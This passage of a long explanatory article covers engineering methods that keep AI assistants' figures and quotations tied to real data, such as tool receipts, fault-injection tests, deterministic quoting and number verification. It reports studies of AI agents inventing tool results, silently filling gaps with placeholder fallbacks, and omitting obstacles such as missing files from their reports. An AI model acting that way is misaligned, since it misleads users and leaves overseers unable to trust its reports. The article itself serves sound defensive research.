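One of their blueprints, in use at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Code identifies the failing server and does not continue until that server has stopped serving customers. The code then saves a copy of the server's memory, analyses the copy and the logs, and searches for similar past cases. It calls the model only after these steps, once to explain the probable cause and once to suggest a fix. An engineer reviews the draft.

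The explanation is still generated text. Engineers accepted about 60% of the drafts unchanged and another 30% after a minor edit.

A similar blueprint for crashes in a phone app cut false reports from about 30% to 8%. Qiu and colleagues credit two checks that stop the process when code cannot match the crash to a source file or find a recent change that might have caused it. When the researchers removed one such check from the memory blueprint, the model explained a memory leak based on an empty file. The percentages are a company's rounded operating figures, not results from a controlled trial, but they show how a fixed step can stop the process before the model guesses.

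Qiu and colleagues also used TravelPlanner, a public test in which a system plans trips under a set of rules. They report that 35.56% of their plans met every requirement, against 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several AI agents share the work. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4. Qiu and colleagues' code removed each restaurant from the list after its first use, and none of their plans repeated a restaurant. ATLAS, which relied on instructions to prevent repeats, repeated restaurants 20 times.

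The size of the overall advantage is doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that the blueprint's 1,000 plans contained 11 violations of common-sense rules, against 275 for ATLAS, yet it also reports that only 54.44% of the blueprint's plans met all of those rules, which would mean that more than 400 broke at least one. In a further test on 100 tasks, the researchers gave ATLAS the blueprint's rules as written instructions, and it still scored 24.5 to the blueprint's 37.2, but the main results, scored in the same way, would give about 64 and 71. The restaurant example is more convincing because the model clearly cannot choose a restaurant that is no longer on the list.

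Code enforces only the rules someone has programmed. The blueprint violated travellers' explicit requests, such as a budget or a type of food, 336 times, compared with 265 times for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues say they had concentrated on the common-sense rules and that further checks would close the gap.

The paper reports no price per task, but its system took 10.2 steps on average, against 14.0 for an agent that chose each action itself. Most of the work is in writing the blueprint. The two blueprints for diagnosing faults were 332 and 290 lines of code, and one for leave requests was 87. This work is worthwhile for procedures that an expert can write down and staff repeat often. A blueprint helps less when the procedure has to be discovered. On simulated science experiments about plant growth and genetics, both the blueprint system and the agent that chose its own actions failed.

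### Programs that run on data the model never sees

Flows and blueprints can't answer a question that nobody planned for, such as how a customer's spending on trains this March compares with last March. A model can write a small program for each new question, and ordinary software can run it on the data. The best-known form is text-to-SQL, in which the model sees the question and the names of the tables and columns, then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

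*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) extends the idea to programs of any kind and demonstrates it on a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife in the United States between 1990 and 2002. The table has 14 columns and is 1.2 megabytes in size. The user asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost, and how many strikes each accounts for.

Code first prepares a description of the table. For a column of numbers, the description gives the range, such as 0 to 7,043,545 for total cost. For a column with few different values, such as species, it lists them all. For other text columns, it gives the number of different values and three examples. The description is 4,018 bytes long (about 1,000 tokens), roughly 1/300 the size of the table. It contains some real values but no complete row. The model receives the description, the question and instructions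 on what kind of program to write.

The model returns a short program in JavaScript, which does the following:

```
for each report in the table:
    read the species
    read the total cost, counting an empty cell as 0
    add 1 to that species' strikes
    add the cost to that species' total
sort the species by total cost, highest first
keep the first five
```

The program runs in the user's browser on all 10,000 reports and produces this answer:

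| Species | Total cost | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada goose | $15.4 million | 190 |
| Unidentified large bird | $10.4 million | 436 |
| Unidentified medium bird | $4.2 million | 3,372 |
| Rock pigeon | $3.3 million | 232 |
| Red-tailed hawk | $2.3 million | 100 |

The browser displays the result without sending it back to the model. The $15.4 million is the sum of the costs in 190 reports, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

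This falls just short of a guarantee by construction, because a program can contain numbers that the model made up. For example, a line that returns 15.4 million is valid JavaScript. Pawlak and colleagues instruct the model not to copy values from the description into the program, but JavaScript doesn't enforce this. They also describe a stricter version in which the model only fills in a form: group by species, count the strikes, add up the cost, sort by cost and keep five. A function the developers wrote then carries out the request. The form has no field where the model could put an answer, but it can express only the kinds of analysis the developers foresaw.

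The user can keep the program and run it on next year's reports without calling the model again. Before each run, code checks that the two columns the program needs are there and stops if one has been renamed. The code does not check units, so if the new file gave costs in thousands of dollars, the totals would be a thousand times too small.

A small model is sometimes enough to write this sort of program. In a small benchmark by Pawlak and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters running on a laptop passed all three tasks in all three attempts, while one of Google's cloud models failed some. Three tasks are too few to show that small models are generally enough.

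In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) add tests before a generated program goes into use. Software checks the program for security faults and syntax errors, runs it, and compares its output with known correct answers. On 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and its inputs, 384 programs passed. The other 16 ran without error but gave wrong results, and only the comparison with known answers caught them.

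Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, and asking the model directly took 552 each time, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses. For a million uses a month, Trooskens and colleagues estimate that the program would cost $555 and asking the model directly would cost $22,000, at Claude Opus 4.5 prices.

The approach works less well when the data is embedded in text. On 5,680 invoices, programs that searched for fixed patterns correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. Programs that called a model to read each field reached 80.0%, the same as using the model alone. But the model generates the value of each field it reads, so that value could be fabricated. A format check will reject a total that contains letters but accept a wrong number.

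These programs therefore suit calculations on tables and other regular data, especially when people repeat them often or the data is confidential. Pawlak and colleagues exclude tasks such as summarising free text or judging a message's tone, because a model has to read the data to do them.

### Real numbers that answer the wrong question

With any of these designs, a user can receive a genuine value that does not answer the question. A customer who asks about a savings account may get the balance of the current account because the model chose the wrong flow. The description of the bird-strike table gives the same range for the repair cost and total cost columns, so a program that used the wrong one would still produce a believable ranking. Even the correct program counts an empty cost as zero, so $15.4 million is the total of the reported costs and may not be the full cost of the damage.

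Databases offer little protection against this. According to *TAHOE* (2026), a database rejects queries that break the rules of the language, but other queries run and return the wrong data. In one example, the query kept only the top result when the user also wanted any results tied with it. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the database queries written by Claude models ran successfully. Yet the best of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, got only 57% of answers right on the more lenient of two measures, or 70% when it also received expert hints about the data.

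Newer models do better on some data. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a tool for exploring each database. The tool let the model see sample rows and query results, which the strict design of Pawlak and colleagues would withhold. The model correctly answered 77.26% of 796 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark with messy data and some errors in its answer key. On 227 new questions about databases published after the model's training ended, it scored 97.4%. Each BIRD question cost about two cents, which would come to more than $70,000 a year for a company that asks 10,000 a day. Giving nearly half of the 227 questions to a much smaller model, which fills in a fixed query form on the company's own hardware, cut the cost by a third without lowering accuracy.

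Accuracy can be far lower when a question depends on a company's private definitions. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,066 questions from one company's finance, personnel and other departments. The best system, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 15.9% correctly when it had the relevant business documents and 21.4% when experts had picked out the applicable rules. On a sample of 212 questions with those rules supplied, human experts scored 84.0% and the agent 20.3%.

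Liao and colleagues also examined 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. In 54.6% of them, the main fault was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition. Another 14.4% covered the wrong period, department or other range of data, and 10.0% grouped or combined the figures wrongly. Stronger models have appeared since, but someone still has to supply company-specific facts, such as that the financial year starts in April.

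A bank can reduce the danger by displaying what the program looked up. Code can print the account, dates and payment types next to a total for train travel, taking them from the query that ran rather than from the model's description of it. The customer may then notice if the total covers the wrong month. When a request fits several flows, the assistant can ask which one the customer means. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer types only "card", and the assistant asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it. For the most important figures, such as the cost of repaying a loan early, staff can write and test the query in advance, so that the model only chooses when to use it.

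Some errors also show up as a mismatch between two figures that should be equal. Pawlak and colleagues describe software for a wealth-management firm that extracts investments from bank statements. Code flags any holding whose stated value differs from its quantity times its price. Before anything enters the client's portfolio, an employee compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the total printed on the statement.

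## How invented data still gets into such programs

Even a program with a sound design can still show an invented figure, because the model wrote it before the tool ran or because a programmer filled a gap with a zero. The reply looks normal in both cases, so someone has to check the logs or run a test that triggers the fault.

### Results the model writes for itself

Many assistants let the model choose which tool to use next. The code around the model, called the harness, sends it prompts, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results. In the older, text-based version, the model writes a line beginning "Action:" that names a tool and its inputs, such as the weather service and the city of Mumbai. The harness runs the tool and adds a line beginning "Observation:" with the result. The model continues from the longer text, and these steps repeat until it writes a line beginning "Final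 Answer:".

The model treats all of this as one text to continue. Token sampling doesn't stop by itself after an action, and a likely continuation of a request for Mumbai's weather is a plausible weather report. The harness therefore has to end generation at a stop sequence, a string that is often "Observation:". If the developer forgets to set one, the model can write the observation as well, and its next steps will build on that invented result as if the tool had returned it.

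In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models in a harness without a stop sequence. Most attempted 200 tasks with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service, and three attempted 50. A rule counted a run as fabricated if the answer stated a result although no tool had returned anything. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are minimum figures, because the rule missed about a third of the cases flagged by a language model judging the same runs.

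The harness also accepted a final answer wherever it found one, even after an action it had not yet run. The nine commercial models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written the action and the final answer together, so the harness ended the run before running the tool. Some of these answers were refusals or blanks rather than invented data. Gurram attributes the rates to the model and harness jointly. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% through a standard tool-calling interface. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but a harness with the same fault would still give a newer model the opportunity to invent data.

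A test that checks only the answer can miss invented data. One simple scoring method, which matched words in the answer against a description of the task, marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the same answers against the tool logs, 5.6% were correct. The sign of invented data is a result in the answer with no earlier tool call in the log.

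This harness needed to stop generation at the end of the action, or reject any final answer that followed an action it hadn't run. Setting "Observation:" as the stop sequence would not have fixed it, because the models went straight from the action to the final answer. Keeping tool results in a separate channel is cleaner. The model sends its request as structured data, and only the harness can create a message that holds a result. The model can still state a false result in its answer, so code should fill the bank's balance slot from the results channel and ignore any balance in the model's text.

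For results that do pass through the model's text, a provenance log records where each value came from. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one that the model cannot forge. Each time the harness runs a tool, it writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, and facts such as the number of results, then signs it with a secret key kept from the model. Code then detects when the model reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, or when the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist.

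In tests on 1,800 constructed replies, 1,200 of them with planted errors, the receipt check caught 94.2% of references to tools that had never run and 87.6% of misstated counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. A receipt proves only what the tool returned, which may itself be false.

### Calls that rest on a false assumption

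Even when every tool runs, the model may have given one an input that refers to something that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent, a system that edits and tests software by itself. In 43.9% of the runs, at least one tool call assumed something false about the project, such as a file that wasn't there. About 81% of the runs had failed at their task, which raises the overall figure, but the share was still 32.3% among the successful ones.

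Most of these mistakes produce a "no such file" error, and the agent tries again after a median of three extra steps. In 30.3% of the episodes the researchers traced, though, it never successfully retried the command and carried on for a median of 18 more steps before failing.

Shan and colleagues propose checking a call's preconditions before running it. For example, if an agent's script imports a component called DVC from the package dvc, code confirms that the package exists, looks for the component inside it, and returns a warning if it isn't there. On 2,508 test actions, the checker caught 72% of the false calls, and 94% of its warnings were right. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, and agents corrected at least 95% of the calls it flagged. When the checker can't tell whether an assumption holds, it lets the call through. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is an error message,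 but a bank should block a payment it can't check.

False assumptions do more damage when the tool call still succeeds. Gurram changed one input of an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request, and compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task. Where all the calls in the altered run executed without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for the agents to notice the mistake and repeat the call correctly. The log shows no problem because a real tool returned a real value. Code can catch the mistake by comparing the city, account or date in the executed call with the one in the user's request.

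### Failures that arrive marked as successes

Web services send a status code with every reply, and 200 means success. A service can send that code with an empty or unreadable reply, which conventional code often passes on without raising an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does with such a reply in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional account, forced it to call the tool, and returned a reply with no usable value.

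Of the answers to 688 questions, 14.1% misled the user. All but one of these invented a value, read missing data as zero or "none", or passed on garbage, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". The other gave a false reason for withholding the value. The rate depended heavily on how the tool labelled its reply. None of the answers was misleading when the status was "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

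Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. Misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. They also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. An instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, so a builder should also have code inspect every tool reply and turn an unusable one into an explicit error before the model sees it. The experiment suggests this would work, but the researchers haven't tested it.

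In longer tasks, a model can still invent data after a tool returns a clear error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and broke one tool in each run. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was still 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file, and it was highest, at 38.3%, when the tool returned only part of the data. One agent reported a total revenue of 32,000.00 "across all rows" when it had received half of them and the true total was $48,750.

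Sethi and colleagues had found the opposite for incomplete replies, with only 3.5% misleading answers. This is probably because their replies broke off before the requested value, which made the gap visible, whereas half a list of sales looks like a whole list. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, telling the agents never to fabricate didn't help with partial data. Having code compare the answer with the tool's output didn't help either, because the sum of half the rows is correct for those rows. The source has to provide the number of rows, and code should not show a total until it has received them all.

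### Zeros, placeholders and mock data

Sometimes the code itself supplies the missing value, and AI tools now write much of that code. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, tested as of November 2025, and found that the tools repeatedly suppressed errors to keep a program running. In a journal app, one tool had used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the service that writes summaries. Every request failed, and users saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary of their entry.

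In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software developer Goedecke describes the same habit in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. When asked to fetch data from a service, an agent may quietly fill in part of it with placeholders. Goedecke suspects that training rewards code that runs, and code with a fallback is more likely to run. Both accounts are based on experience with particular tools and don't report how often this happens. The tools have also changed since DAPLab's tests. Human programmers write fallbacks too, so code needs checking whether a person or an AI wrote it.

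A common fallback takes only a few characters. In JavaScript, the expression `cost || 0` gives the cost, unless JavaScript treats the cost as empty, in which case it gives 0. That covers more cases than a programmer may have had in mind:

| In the file | What the program gets | Result of `cost \|\| 0` |
|---|---|---|
| A cost of zero | 0 | 0 |
| An empty cell | Empty text | 0 |
| "1,200", with a comma | "Not a number" after conversion | 0 |
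| A renamed column | Undefined | 0 |

A program invents data when it replaces a missing value with zero. Suppose three reports cover one incident each, and the first gives a cost of 500, the second gives none and the third gives 700. The program's total of 1,200 is right for the recorded costs, as in the bird-strike program. But it divides that total by three and gets an average of 400, when the two known costs average 600. If someone renames the cost column, the program treats every cost as zero and still runs.

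Deleting the `|| 0` can make the result worse. JavaScript joins a number and empty text as text instead of adding them, so `500 + "" + 700` gives `"500700"`.

The proper remedy is to give missing values their own type. The function that reads a cell returns either a number marked as known or a "missing" marker with a reason, such as "not reported" or "unreadable". Some programming languages, including Rust, will not compile a program that adds these values without handling the missing case. The program can then display a total such as "1,200, from two of three reports".

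If a single value such as a bank balance is missing, the program should fail closed and show "balance not available". A default is acceptable only if the source supplies it, for example when the tariff states that accounts without a listed fee are free. Reviewers can search the code for `|| 0`, its equivalents in other languages, and error handlers that return data. Developers can keep mock data in a separate folder that they leave out of the finished product.

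### The scanners that swapped digits

A program can alter data without using a language model. In August 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers in the documents they copied. One building plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three.

To keep files small, the scanner looked for similar patches of the page, stored one and used it in place of the others. In small print a 6 can resemble an 8, and the scanner then printed a sharp but wrong digit, without the blur that would have made a reader doubt it. Xerox released a software correction later that month.

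If the bank had scanned its tariff on such a machine, a provenance log would trace a wrong fee to the scan and show that the two match. The log therefore has to go back to the original document, and it should record each conversion along the way. The simplest protection is to load the figures from the file in which staff wrote the tariff rather than from an image of it. If only a paper copy exists, an employee can compare the figures with the page, or code can check them against other information on it, such as a printed total.

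### Obstacles missing from the report

A report can also mislead even when every figure in it is genuine. Suppose a customer asks for a year's spending and the file for one month is missing. If the model adds up the other eleven months and doesn't mention the gap, the customer will assume the total covers the whole year.

The newest models still do this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

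The harness has a record of the missing file because it tried to open it and failed. Code can list every file that failed to open directly beneath the model's summary, so the builder doesn't have to depend on the summary to include them. If the missing file is essential, code can withhold the total.

### Breaking a source on purpose

Most of these faults stay hidden while everything works. A fault-injection test brings them out by deliberately breaking one part of the system and recording what the user sees. For the bank's assistant, the tests might include these:

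| What the tester does | What the customer should see | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the ledger | "Balance not available" | £0.00, or any other amount |
| Makes the ledger report success with no balance | "Balance not available" | The same |
| Returns half of the month's payments | A notice that the list is incomplete | An ordinary-looking total |
| Sets a test balance to £7,913.46 | £7,913.46 | A different figure |
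| Blocks a card freeze but reports success | "We could not confirm the freeze" | "Your card is frozen" |

The second test matters because a disconnected service usually produces an error, which programs and models handle better than a silent fault. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) uses only silent faults, in which the tool returns status 200 and a well-formed reply with its content missing. The unusual balance follows an idea in *ToolFailBench* (2026), which includes tasks where the tool's value differs from the one the model probably learned in training. If the learned value appears in the answer, the model did not use the tool's value.

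In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a fault similar to the blocked card freeze. They suppressed changes to airline reservations while the tool still reported success. An agent can detect this by reading the reservation again, but it may do so too late. Across four types of fault, there were 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 27 of those runs, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used that information. Code can avoid the problem by reading the record back after every change and confirming the change to the customer only if the record shows it.

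Language models score runs more consistently when the categories are simple. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into detailed types of behaviour, and the models agreed on 67%. They agreed on 94% when they only had to decide whether an answer was correct, fabricated or an honest report of failure.

The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that the researchers had set up to fail. Gurram found a more misleading case in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose error rate was about 95% whether or not he corrupted its tool calls. The model had made no tool call in 165 of 175 runs.

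## Inserting quotations and figures without the model retyping them

A fixed slot works for a balance at the top of a reply, but many answers need a figure or a quotation in the middle of a sentence that the model writes. The model can put a marker there instead. The marker points to a record, and code looks up the record and displays its contents. For the bank's assistant, the model might write this:

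```
You have {balance} in your account. The {charge} is an {fee_name}.
The tariff has this rule: {quote tariff-4.2}
```

Code then fills in £412.60, £15, the name of the fee and the paragraph stored as section 4.2 of the tariff. The developer who wanted a friendlier message could have had one this way without letting the model write the balance. Everything that code inserts is guaranteed by construction. The model still chooses the markers and writes the words around them, so it can pick the wrong record or describe a record incorrectly.

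### Copying quotations from the source

In 2024 Matt Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a quotation method they call deterministic quoting. They started with an ordinary system that searches a set of documents and gives the relevant passages to a model.

Code first splits the documents into chunks of about a paragraph, because the system displays whole chunks and a full page would be too long to read each time. Each chunk gets a unique reference. One example reference consists of the 2019 version of ICD-10 (the international classification of diseases), the chapter on the nervous system, and the code G43.1 (migraine with aura). When a search finds a chunk, the system passes it to the model with its reference. The prompt instructs the model to cite chunks in the same format, quote whole sections and keep its own commentary separate.

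The model's reply contains a reference and the model's copy of the passage. Code discards the copy, since the model may have altered it, and looks up the reference. If the reference exists, the code inserts the stored text. If it doesn't, the model made up the reference, and the code treats the quotation as invalid. Readers see the inserted text in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's commentary on a white background.

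Invetech compared this with a standard system built on ChatGPT 4, using 60 cases from a private dataset. No quotation in a blue box differed from its source, as the design ensures. Hallucinations outside the box fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one, but with so few cases the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Invetech had not expected the commentary to improve and had only wanted to avoid making it worse. The quotation was relevant in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for the standard system, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%.

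A model can also fail to follow the instruction and answer without quoting anything. Invetech suggests using code to detect and reject such answers. A builder can also prevent the model from writing an unknown reference by restricting which tokens it can output.

### Placing values inside the model's sentences

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, apply the same idea to tables of data. In their method, SymGen, the model receives the statistics of a basketball game and writes a summary with field names in place of values, such as `{{ visitor.city }}`, which code replaces with "Portland". The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of a team's points in the first two quarters, and code works out the result. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined". In tests on biographies,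 basketball summaries and obituaries, this happened in at most 4% of the texts.

Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and found that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's pointed to the right field. For comparison, a program searched the text for values that appeared in the table and linked each one to a matching field. Only 35% of those links were right for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, because the same number can appear in many places in the table. A check that £15 appears somewhere in the ledger has the same weakness, since it could match a different charge.

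Writing in this format made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4's share fell only from 94% to 88%, and current models would probably show a smaller drop. The summaries of basketball games also matched the human-written ones slightly less closely than ordinary model output did, while the biographies were about as good.

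SymGen does not stop the model from typing a value instead of a field name, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct value may be false. A developer can add code that rejects any draft with a digit outside the markers. This check would catch "£15" but not "fifteen pounds", and like Boulanger's hospital filter, it would miss fabricated claims that contain no number.

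### Checking a figure that the model has typed

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method, developed at the World Bank, in which the model still types the number, but code marks it as verified only if it matches a record. Each record has an identifier, an indicator such as economic growth, a country, a year, a value, a unit, and details such as the version of the dataset. The model puts its number in a tag with the record's identifier, for example `<claim id="0328">5.7</claim>`. Code then finds record 0328 and compares its value with the model's number under a policy that specifies how closely they must agree.

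Suppose that the record gives the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 as 5.7%. An exact policy accepts only that number. A rounding policy rounds both the model's number and the stored one, then checks whether the results are equal:

| The model's number | Exact | One decimal place | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 5.74 | Not verified | Verified | Verified |
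| 6 | Not verified | Not verified | Verified |
| 6.4 | Not verified | Not verified | Verified |
| 5.7, without a tag | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |

Under the whole-number policy, 6 passes because 5.7 rounds to 6. Yet one of Solatorio's examples of a hallucinated number is a model giving this growth rate as 6% instead of the official 5.7%. Under a policy this loose, that answer would be displayed as verified.

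The formula also accepts numbers that are not rounded versions of the stored value. Because 6.4 also rounds to 6, the code would verify growth of 6.4%, which no source reported. Builders can prevent this by rounding only the stored value, to as many decimal places as the model wrote, and requiring the result to equal the model's number. Then 5.7 and 6 pass, while 5.74 and 6.4 fail.

Requiring an exact match can be too strict. The World Bank's database stores the growth rate as 5.69201612823412, so when the model wrote 5.69% in Solatorio's demonstration, the check failed and the number appeared with a warning. Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match for drug doses, a match to one decimal place for economic growth, and a match within a tolerance for journalism, if the text includes a word such as "about". For this growth rate, a 5% tolerance would accept "about 5.9%" but reject "about 6%".

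Solatorio proves a soundness theorem: if code marks a number as verified, the number matches a record under the policy. The proof is short, because code adds the mark only after finding such a record. Solatorio also proves that the method is fail-closed, meaning that a number gets no mark if it has no tag, refers to a record that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. A stricter policy can remove marks but never add any. The model can't obtain a mark by writing "verified" or a tick, because the display code ignores such text when it assigns marks. The code should also delete those symbols, since a reader could mistake a typed tick for a real one.

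"Fail closed" means less here than elsewhere, because a number that fails the check stays on the screen, either without a mark or with a warning. A bank that promises to show no fabricated figures would have to hide that number. The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest models do so reasonably often, but gives no rate.

Soundness applies only to the number, not to the sentence around it. If the model writes about growth in 2023 but tags the record for 2024, code will still mark 5.7 as verified. Code can display the record's country and year beside the number, like the dates beside the bank's total for train travel, so that readers can spot the mismatch. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 was "projected" to be 5.69%, although the record it received did not describe the figure as a projection.

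When the reader needs only the source's figure, code can use the tag to find the record, then replace the model's number with the stored value, rounded as the source rounds it. This guarantees by construction that the figure comes from the record, and nobody has to choose a matching policy. The method works for single values. Ratios and totals, which Solatorio leaves to future work, need a calculation in code, as in SymGen.

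### What the citation features of commercial models promise

Several companies now build pointers into their models' programming interfaces. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, describes a Claude feature that is close to deterministic quoting. The service splits each document into sentences, and the model cites them in a standard format. Code then converts each citation into a location and the text at that location. The model does not write out the quotation, so the developer does not pay for it as output. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the feature handles the difficult parts of Yeung's method, though developers still have to find the relevant documents.

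In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic adds in a separate guide that the feature will not cite a document or location that the developer did not supply. These guarantees cover whether the cited passage exists, not whether it supports the model's sentence.

Developers can also use the feature to extract data by asking for one field per line, each with a citation. Anthropic tells them to check that every field has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. The model still generates each value, so code should also check that the value appears in the cited passage.

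Citations from some other companies contain no text from the source. The table compares Anthropic's feature with the one in Cohere's *RAG Citations*, with the web search tools of OpenAI and Google, and with the file citations in OpenAI's programming reference:

| Feature | What a citation contains | Source text included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | The document, the location and the passage | Yes |
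| Cohere, supplied documents | Part of the answer and the source document | Yes |
| OpenAI, web search | The page's address and title, and a position in the answer | No |
| OpenAI, files | The file's identifier and name, and a position in the answer | No |
| Google, web search | The page's address and title, and a position in the answer | No |

The labels can mislead a developer. Google's sample code prints a line headed "Cited text" under each source. In one example, the line under an Al Jazeera address is a sentence from the model's own answer, about Spain beating England 2-1 in the Euro 2024 final. A developer who quoted it as Al Jazeera's would be fabricating a quotation, even though the score is right.

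In Cohere's citations, the "text" field contains part of the answer, and another field contains the source. In Cohere's "accurate" mode, the model writes its answer first and then adds the citations. Cohere promises that these citations line up more precisely with the words of the answer, but it doesn't promise that the answer is correct.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends that developers who supply their own documents to OpenAI's models have the model write only a source's identifier and use their own code to find the source. The suggested prompt tells the model never to invent an identifier, but the sample code checks only that the identifier consists of permitted characters, so an invented "block99" would pass. The developer has to add the lookup step from deterministic quoting, in which code rejects any identifier that doesn't match a known source.

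### Genuine quotations that mislead

A quotation can be exact but irrelevant to the question. In about 8% of Invetech's cases, the model chose an irrelevant quotation or irrelevant data. For example, a customer who asks about overdraft fees might see an accurate paragraph about fees for foreign payments.

The quotation may also leave out something important. Suppose the bank's tariff reads, "We charge no fee for the first two days. This does not apply to student accounts." A system that can cite single sentences might show a student only the first. To avoid this, Invetech divides documents where a reader would expect a break. Anthropic lets developers supply their own blocks of text, which the service does not split further, so the bank could put each rule and its exceptions in one block. If an exception is in a footnote on another page, someone has to move it into the block.

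Invetech warns that a collection may contain several revisions of the same document, which makes it hard to give each chunk a unique reference. If last year's tariff and this year's share a reference, the code may insert the old rule. The bank should remove withdrawn tariffs from the collection and include each tariff's starting date in its reference, so that the customer can see the date too.

### Whether readers trust the unverified text as well

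Solatorio warns that users may take a verification mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer, but leaves studying their behaviour to future work. Invetech reports that its users intuitively understood the difference between the blue box and the model's commentary, but gives no measurements.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the effect. Models highlighted the facts in their answers that came from the user's question, and people with limited time judged whether the answers were correct. With highlights, people took 47 seconds on average instead of 62 and were better at recognising correct answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right. An answer can repeat a fact correctly and then reason badly from it, much as a bank's reply can combine a genuine balance with an invented refund rule. The test is imperfect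 because the models placed the highlights and no code verified them.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested references that code had inserted. They asked 60 people to look for errors in basketball summaries, some of which let the reader hover over a number to see where it came from. To create an error, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two, so hovering over the number would show the wrong field. When people could see the references, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

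Few readers follow links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if these were random links taken from other people's questions, although they trusted answers with valid links more than those with random ones. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Those who checked gave lower ratings, possibly only because people check when they already have doubts.

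Other experiments found more benefit from showing sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers and more on correct ones, whereas an explanation from the model increased reliance on both. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check answers that a model had drawn from a document. People who saw passages retrieved by a search program worked faster than those who had the full document, and checked about as well. Those who saw a model's explanation were also fast, but trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

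These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Ding and colleagues, who measured how much people said they trusted an answer rather than whether they accepted false ones. Together, the findings support showing the source passage next to the figure or claim, since most people will not open a link and a model's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

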